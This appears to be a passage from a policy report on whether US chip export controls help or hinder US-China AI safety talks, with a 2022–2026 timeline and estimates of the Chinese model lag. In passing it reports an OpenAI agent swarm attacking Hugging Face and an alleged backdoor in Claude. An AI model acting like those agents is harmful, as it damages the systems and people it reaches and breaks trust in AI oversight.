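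Some Chinese commentators might reject even that offer. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), experts argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. If both positions count as containment, any other American proposal probably would too. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, expects American companies to ask everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Washington could answer this more specific objection by giving China a way to check that American companies had slowed down, but statements alone would not be enough.

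### Tsinghua's warning

Nine days before Amodei's essay, Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned that reciprocal restrictions could start a cycle of escalation and undermine the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had just agreed to restart.

Xiao's examples come from both countries. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the American frontier, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Washington also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and some power equipment. A Chinese national database of software vulnerabilities reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using the model. Xiao blames export controls, sanctions and the habit of treating every development in AI as part of a rivalry. Unlike most of the official statements, her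 article also criticises Beijing, which she says has not set out a clear public agenda for the talks and has let Americans propose many of the topics.

She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a dialogue, to tone down the language of rivalry, and to leave room for technical experts to meet. She also wants researchers to take part without worrying that it will make later travel harder. She doesn't ask Washington to lift the chip controls. The United States would give up very little by following her request about timing, but it didn't do so in November 2026, when BIS issued the remote-access rule just before Trump's planned meeting with Xi.

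Xiao's proposals are also modest. She suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks, shared methods for testing models, and emergency contacts in each government. Her warning is good evidence that a well-informed Chinese scholar thinks restrictions can damage talks, but she doesn't say what would make Beijing accept a cap on AI development.

Stan reports that other Chinese researchers criticised the slowdown plan in Global Times after Amodei's essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei admits a slowdown would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang blames the pursuit of that lead together with the restrictions. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, is mainly concerned with the language. In a point similar to the securitisation argument, he said that once people describe AI as decisive for national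 security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and stops being an ordinary business.

### Fudan's more hopeful reading

Three research assistants at an AI governance centre in Shanghai wrote Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) shortly after the May summit. They call the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" but expect little comprehensive cooperation soon.

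The Fudan scholars' reaction to US lead rhetoric is surprisingly mild. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". They see this as an attempt to negotiate from strength, but also as an admission that China is now a peer that Washington has to include. They think his focus on keeping models away from terrorists and criminals gave both governments an acceptable reason to talk. They are warier of his plan to put "U.S. values" into AI standards and spread those standards abroad, and they doubt that the American lead is as large as he claims. Their article is a small piece of evidence that Chinese scholars can support talks despite American boasts about leading.

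They take chips more seriously, calling them "the most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". The US government had allowed H200 sales by the time they wrote, but they complain that it takes a share of the revenue and that testing the chips in the United States raises fears of tampering. They say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure. They also blame continuing pressure in Washington to tighten controls, including Anthropic's memo.

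Neither Xiao nor the Fudan scholars mention Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. When they discuss American attitudes, they respond to officials such as Bessent and companies such as Anthropic. Someone in Beijing may well have read it, but these scholars pay more attention to Americans who control chips or models.

### What Chinese companies want

Chinese AI companies want more compute, especially for work that Chinese chips can't yet do well, according to Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Washington reportedly approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Lee says, however, that China's security hawks distrust American chips and will tolerate them only until China can supply its own.

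A chips-for-safety trade is harder to design because it would appeal most to companies, which don't negotiate AI agreements. It would appeal least to security officials, who would probably have some say over whether foreigners could inspect a Chinese data centre.

Chinese companies also suffer from limits on access to American models. Anthropic left Chinese organisations out of early access to Mythos. The resulting fear of cyberattacks affects Chinese telecoms and logistics firms as well as AI developers, and more chips wouldn't solve that problem.

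### What each country tells its own people

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) may be the most useful comparison of the two countries because it excludes international declarations and uses documents written mainly for domestic readers. Officials who want something from Washington have more reason to exaggerate when they speak to it than when they write a technical standard for Chinese companies.

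The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them in the original languages. The documents included laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers labelled passages by the risk or method of governance they covered, which produced 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed any differences in their judgments until they reached the same answer.

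| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that people can't explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |
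| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and compute; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on the subjects that matter least to a treaty. On dangerous capabilities, the two countries sometimes used similar words for different worries. For example, a Chinese test of AI models listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American documents focused more on whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon. Chinese standard-setters did include AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard, but removed the passage from a later draft.

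A cap on compute would come closest to "controls on data and compute", where the overlap was weak. The researchers define weak overlap as most of the evidence pointing to different understandings or emphases, so it doesn't show that China would reject a cap. Some Chinese legal scholars and companies had proposed licences that could depend on how much compute a model used. But the weak overlap suggests that negotiators would start with less agreement on a cap than on testing.

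The findings describe early 2024. About 85% of the American quotations came from executive-branch documents, particularly President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. China has since revised its safety framework. The study can't show whether the chip controls reduced the overlap, because the researchers didn't compare documents from before and after October 2022. But they found a fair amount of common ground after 18 months of controls, including on protecting model weights from theft. They recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from non-state actors, which is also where Xiao sees the best chance of early cooperation.

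### How much to believe

Chinese officials may say the United States is trying to contain China because they believe it, because they want better terms, or because their government expects them to say it. If officials with each of these motives are equally likely to complain, the complaint doesn't help identify the motive.

Some Chinese commentary does look repetitive. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, a March 2025 commentary, compares American policy with COCOM, the Cold War technology embargo. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, from the same month, attacks both the chip bans and America's "obsession with 'leading'". The September 2026 editorial has much the same theme. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty while under the COCOM embargo, so the comparison is less discouraging for US-China agreements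 than it sounds.

Xiao's criticism of Beijing makes her complaint about Washington more credible, because someone who was only repeating the official line would have left that criticism out. She may still be careful about what she publishes, and as an advocate of dialogue she has a reason to emphasise threats to it.

Internal records would be much better evidence. Stalin's files gave historians reason to doubt that he ever expected an agreement on the Baruch Plan, but they became available only decades later. Anyone deciding chip policy now will need to look at what Beijing does, particularly when it gives something up to do it.

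The best example so far is the H200. After Washington allowed sales of the chip to China, Beijing slowed the purchases while officials argued about dependence on American technology, according to Lee, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. This suggests that Beijing's fear of relying on American suppliers is real, and that it wasn't complaining about the controls only to get more chips. It also counts against McGuire's view that China wants talks mainly to get American technology, at least for the H200. But Beijing may have been protecting its own chipmakers or holding out for something better. Even if it does fear depending on American chips, it may not believe that limits on AI are a trap.

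Another test of the complaints' sincerity is whether they continue after the United States eases the controls. They continued after January 2026, as the Fudan article shows, but shifted from the refusal to sell chips to the conditions of sale. A sincere critic would object to conditions that looked insulting or unsafe, but a negotiator who had won one concession and wanted another would also object. The test would work better after a larger concession with fewer conditions.

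In an earlier case, in May 2025, the US government revoked a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI chips and strengthened other chip controls at the same time. China Daily's *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025) treated both moves as long-term containment. It is unclear whether the newspaper ignored the concession out of habit or correctly judged that the new measures outweighed it.

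According to Lee, Chinese officials were sceptical when Anthropic first announced Mythos, and treated its abilities as American hype or an excuse for restricting Chinese access. They later began to worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support an agreement on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

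This happened while the chip controls were still in force, so suspicion of American motives didn't stop Chinese officials from taking a danger seriously once they believed it was real. The change also gives the lead strategy some support, because an American advantage was part of what frightened Beijing into wanting to talk. But Lee also says Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog its rivals, and she expects it to develop agents faster while it writes rules for them.

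## The record of chip controls and AI talks from 2022 to 2026

If chip controls make Beijing refuse agreements on AI, talks should have gone worse after Washington tightened the controls and better after it eased them. The table lists the main changes in the controls alongside the official steps the two governments took together on AI. It leaves out statements by larger groups of countries, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both governments signed.

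| Date | Change in US chip controls | US-China step on AI | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tightened: first controls on advanced chips and tools | – | – |
| October 2023 | Tightened: new thresholds catch more chips | – | – |
| November 2023 | – | Woodside: the presidents agree to hold talks | Dialogue (agreed) |
| May 2024 | – | Geneva: first official talks | Dialogue (held) |
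| November 2024 | – | Lima: humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
| December 2024 | Tightened: chipmaking tools and fast memory | – | – |
| January 2025 | Tightened on paper: AI Diffusion Rule | – | – |
| April 2025 | Tightened: Nvidia's H20 needs a licence | – | – |
| May 2025 | Mixed: BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule, strengthens other controls | – | – |
| July 2025 | Eased: Washington says it will allow H20 sales again | – | – |
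| September 2025 | Tightened: restrictions reach subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | – | – |
| November 2025 | Eased: Washington shelves the subsidiaries rule | – | – |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Eased: H200 sales become possible | – | – |
| May 2026 | – | Beijing: the presidents agree to new talks | Dialogue (agreed) |
| June 2026 | Tightened: Commerce Department moves to close "loopholes" | – | – |
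| September 2026 | – | Washington: a channel for AI incidents, and more talks | Incident channel (agreed) |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightened: remote-access rule | – | – |
| 19 November 2026 | – | Shenzhen: human involvement in major military action, according to the US side | Declaration, at most |

### From Woodside to Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, a month after BIS tightened its thresholds. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The new thresholds evidently hadn't deterred them.

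The talks the two presidents authorised took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and, by American accounts, went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Americans took the presidents' instructions seriously while the Chinese, though courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

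The official summaries were friendlier. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both sides signalled interest in continuing, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans also raised their own complaint about the misuse of AI, including by China. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, with the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator in supporting roles.

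Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risks. A government with that view would raise its biggest technology grievance at almost any such meeting. The controls took up part of the Geneva talks, but that doesn't mean Chinese officials had considered a limit on AI and decided it was a trap.

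Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, comes closer to saying that. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" view any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He had little reason to exaggerate how much the controls hurt diplomacy, because he helped carry out what The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes as a "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations ahead of China in chips and AI.

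But he was giving an American's impression of Chinese thinking, and he didn't say the controls had caused the suspicion. If Beijing would see a trap in any American proposal for limits, lifting the controls might change little. Some of the suspicion predates October 2022, and so do American restrictions. Sullivan credits the first Trump administration with pioneering this kind of restriction when it stopped China from getting the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines.

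Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, also warned before the autumn 2026 talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". Beijing had accepted a rule about AI while every chip control was still in force. But the rule included no way to check compliance and didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted to do, so it was an easy test of whether Chinese suspicion would prevent an agreement.

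### The gap in 2025

Weeks after Lima, the Biden administration tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and memory. China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons. Many saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The two governments then took no official joint step on AI for about 18 months.

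Washington's own lack of interest may explain the long gap in talks after this large tightening, although the sequence is the critics' best case on dates alone. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Geopolitechs also calls the US government "relatively lukewarm" about it. The gap would be much better evidence that the controls did harm if Washington had wanted to meet and Beijing had refused.

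American chip policy went back and forth during that time. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. BIS announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally repeal it until November 2026, according to Legal 500. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to meet the earlier limits. This amounted to a ban, but in July the administration said it would let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

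In September 2025, the US extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a trade truce that suspended both measures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

This episode offers evidence for both sides of the dispute. An American restriction provoked a Chinese one within weeks, and Beijing was willing to bargain over export controls. But the two governments traded concessions only on restrictions, not on AI safety, and Beijing had shown that it had leverage too.

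### How the talks restarted

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. At the summit, the two presidents agreed to hold talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they hadn't discussed chip controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

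Trump was asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. He said that "we are leading China by a lot" and that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", but that he wanted some anyway. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, had said that month that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. These remarks are better evidence than anything Chinese officials have said that the idea of a race gets in the way of limits, but the reluctance they describe was in Washington.

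Experts disagree about why Beijing became more willing to discuss AI safety. Center gives three reasons: more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, China's leaders speak about them more openly, and China has gained confidence from having several capable models. By contrast, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times, in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind.

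Daniel Remler led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks. He says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories say they may never catch up. But he thinks it would be "a huge leap" to assume that Beijing therefore wants to negotiate, particularly from a position of disadvantage.

Chan's explanation would support the case for a US lead, and Center's would support the view that a narrower gap makes agreement easier. We can't tell from the timing which explanation is right, because Chinese models got much better between 2024 and 2026, and in the same period the best American model gained an ability that caused widespread alarm.

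### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

Within weeks of the Beijing summit, the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip industry. China's commerce ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026), but did not mention the planned AI talks in its statement. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead those talks, said the "biggest risk" on AI for America was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

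By July the two governments had announced few details of the dialogue. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that talking was worthwhile because it showed Washington where Chinese AI was going. She said it would also help the United States understand Chinese vulnerabilities and even "how to exploit it". That is a reasonable argument to make to sceptical Americans, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese official who already suspected a trap.

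The two sides were supposed to hold at least one session before Xi's visit to Washington in September, but a week before the visit this looked "entirely unlikely", according to Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who blamed a stalemate over the agenda. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all, and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax" and accusing China of fuelling opposition to American data centres. The June tightening may have added to the delay, but none of these people mentioned it.

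Bessent then gave critics of race rhetoric a strong example. In early September, about ten days before he was due to discuss AI with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, he told Breitbart that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing "shared risks". Bessent and He Lifeng agreed in principle to coordinate.

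On 26 September, after a three-day summit, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They would also continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", and many official statements from this period use that term or "SI".)

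So Beijing agreed to something more demanding than talks, less than three weeks after the American negotiator had said that losing to China would leave no future. This is evidence against the idea that one provocative speech is enough to drive China away, but the rhetoric may still have delayed the session or weakened the agreement.

AI incidents probably mattered more to both governments. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Chan says China was watching such cases very closely. Days before the summit, Xi's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article reflected what Xi's government was saying privately. A government with that worry would want a channel for reporting incidents, whatever it thought of American chip policy.

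Building the channel is also much harder than announcing it. In an autumn VOA article, Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Chan suggests that the two sides would focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve.

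China tightened its own controls between the September and November summits. On 16 October its ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The proposals would ban exports of AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and would require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Some of these restrictions could serve a shared interest in preventing misuse. They also show that China, like the United States, now seeks to withhold AI technology while discussing AI safety. Washington did not cancel the talks over the proposals.

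### The rule and the negotiator who wanted it

Bessent set out the plan for Shenzhen in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The talks were meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

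Six days later, hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule. Bessent, the main American negotiator on AI safety, was also the rule's main supporter. He had pushed for this kind of action for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, while Lutnick, whose department issued the rule, had wanted a softer approach. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

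Remler takes this as a deliberate message that Bessent considers cooperation on AI risks a priority, but not at the expense of limits on chip exports. A Chinese official could find the combination consistent or threatening. Trump seemed aware of the problem when he told reporters on the day of the rule that one view in his team was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to go "down and dirty". He wouldn't say which was right.

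The struggle between Bessent and Lutnick may explain the timing of the rule as much as any plan for dealing with Beijing does.

Beijing objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement mentioned withdrawing from the AI dialogue.

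On 18 November Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, which he had never done for another leader. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day of their talks.

### What the two sides say they agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule is broader. It would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an operation. Later in the interview, Bessent used the narrower version, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

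The Chinese account is vaguer. According to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was Xi's own statement, and it did not mention military action. It closely resembles his speech in Shanghai in July. China also said in its readout that the two sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI, according to NDTV. The White House had not published its own account when reporters wrote about the summit.

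Beijing's version doesn't confirm the commitment Bessent described, though the two accounts are compatible, since a government that wants human control of AI in general would presumably want it in war. In Lima, both governments affirmed a specific sentence about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement would cover far more military activity, but the evidence for it is one official's description on television, and it doesn't count as a declaration unless Beijing confirms it.

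Trump went further at a press conference the same day, saying that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date. The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements may not conflict, since a deal between two governments needn't be globalist.

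He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference. Cui Fan, a professor at a Beijing university, interpreted these remarks calmly in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. That is close to what Amodei and Bessent say they want, and Cui didn't call it a trap in the remarks the newspaper chose to print.

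Chips hardly came up in public. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese readout mentioned them, and American officials had insisted beforehand that the controls were not up for negotiation. Remler expected Chinese officials to bring them up in private anyway. Bessent and He had also planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing models and the incident channel. Press accounts of the summit give no threshold for reporting an incident and no date for opening the channel. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

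### Beijing's response after the summit

China soon had an easy way to retaliate, which was to let its ban on mineral exports to the United States return as scheduled on 28 November. It had introduced the ban after the chip controls of December 2024 and suspended it a year later. On 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) points out that the ministry did this even though it had said the remote-access rule broke the two leaders' understandings. Press reports up to the end of November describe no Chinese countermeasure against the rule.

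A Chinese trade scholar called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted to VOA that the suspension lasts only two months and abolishes nothing, since exporters still need licences and China still bans sales to American military users. The suspension now ends shortly after the tariff truce expires on 10 January. Beijing may have decided not to retaliate, or it may be delaying retaliation until it is more useful.

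There were reasons to wait, as BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 18 January and Trump had sent mixed signals about chips. He said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and wouldn't mind selling none, but he had suggested that Blackwell chips might be available in two or three years. On 23 November he helped Huang, who opposes strict controls, get his job back. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

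The truce was already under strain for other reasons. On 25 November Washington announced a plan for new tariffs, including 20% on China, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond. If China restricts minerals in early 2027, it will be hard to tell whether chip controls or tariffs were the cause.

Some controls would probably provoke Beijing more than this one did. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill before Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment was likely to be "a pretty big red line". Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the new Congress to press for stricter controls.

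### Whether talks stopped after tightenings

Most of the tightenings in the table (October 2022 and every change in 2025) couldn't have stopped AI talks, because there were none at the time. Four others came when the two governments had talks planned or recently under way. After October 2023 and November 2026, the presidents met within weeks and made a little progress on AI. After December 2024 there was a long gap, and after June 2026 a planned session was delayed, but American reluctance at least partly explains both.

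Beijing sometimes cancels talks in protest. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. It has retaliated against chip controls by restricting mineral exports, but there is no public sign that it has called off AI talks over them. The record therefore weighs fairly heavily against the critics' claim that chip controls undercut dialogue.

This test is flawed, though, because governments choose when to tighten controls and may avoid doing so when it would do the most damage. Trump held back some tougher chip limits before Shenzhen and said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." The record therefore contains mainly the tightenings that American leaders thought the relationship could survive.

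The truce and the two leaders' rapport also made 2026 unusual. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in an article carried by NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option", because China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and Trump is friendlier than many of his officials. In her view, the remote-access rule gave Beijing more reason to be warm to Trump. If she is right, China might have gone ahead with the meeting because of the controls, to try to prevent worse ones. The controls would then have given Washington some leverage, but Beijing would tend to prefer talks about chips to talks about safety, as happened in Geneva.

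AI is also part of a much larger negotiation. Bessent and Greer, who handle trade, are the administration's main negotiators with China, and the New York agenda covered AI, trade and rare earths together. Thorbecke argues that safety talks should be kept apart from the economic contest. The practical case for this is strong, because when the same people negotiate everything together, a dispute over soybeans or tariffs can delay an incident channel, although a tariff deal can also revive stalled talks on one.

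### Whether easing brought safety commitments

The three clear or partial easings between May and November 2025 and the later opening to the H200 all came without a Chinese commitment on AI. This is weak evidence against a chips-for-safety trade, because Washington doesn't seem to have asked for such a commitment. It tied the H20 to magnets and the subsidiaries rule to rare earths.

The closest thing to a Chinese concession in return for H200 access is the May 2026 agreement to hold talks, which came about four months after the H200 rule. But Greer said the summit didn't deal with chip controls, and Beijing was blocking H200 purchases at the time, so it would be odd for China to make a concession to get them. Alarm about Mythos explains the timing better.

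The defenders' theory hasn't been clearly tested either. They expect pressure to make Beijing offer more, but Washington loosened the controls in 2025 and early 2026 and has since said that they aren't negotiable. The November 2026 rule was too recent to have reduced China's compute by the time of the summit. American superiority in AI, as shown by Anthropic's Mythos model, may well have helped persuade Beijing to negotiate, but Anthropic built Mythos after months in which Washington was relaxing its restrictions.

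### The absence of a verified limit

No step from 2022 to 2026 came close to a verified limit. There is no public record of either government proposing one, so Beijing has had no American cap to reject as a trap. Center describes a "mega treaty" to slow AI as unlikely and recommends small agreements on narrow security risks, with a formula to "test, press and verify" whatever China promises. None of the agreements so far includes such a formula.

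Trump's position is enough to explain this absence. He refused to slow AI down in September, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and promised joint guardrails in November without saying what they were. Chinese distrust of the chip controls may also be an obstacle to a verified limit, but it would matter only once an American president wanted one.

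## The size of the US lead and China's dependence on US chips

The United States has leverage over China only if it is ahead and China needs what it withholds. Either condition can hold without the other, since China could be far behind and still not want the chips on offer, or nearly level and need American chips to stay there.

### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese AI models lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The lag ranged from four months to 14, which was how long it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Epoch combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the lag on a given day by counting back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model.

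In 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. From January to late May, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. Epoch counted an open model as caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the best models since September 2024.

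The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of programming, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning and cyber skills. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, the same lead McGuire assumes. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model was about as capable as an American one released six months earlier.

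The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institute found that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, and a model nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks against a company's network. It had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, from October 2026, of a six to seven month lag in cyber skills.

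| Source | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, general ability, 2023–25 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability, June 2026 | 6 months |
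| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattacks, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyberattacks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Some observers think the gap has nearly closed. In April, Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building web pages. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3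 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In the ranking that article cites, Kimi K3 placed above GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old.

The measured size of the US lead depends heavily on how hard the tests are. On two of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96%, so those tests could show almost no gap between them. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. CAISI's scores across all its tests imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 would succeed half the time.

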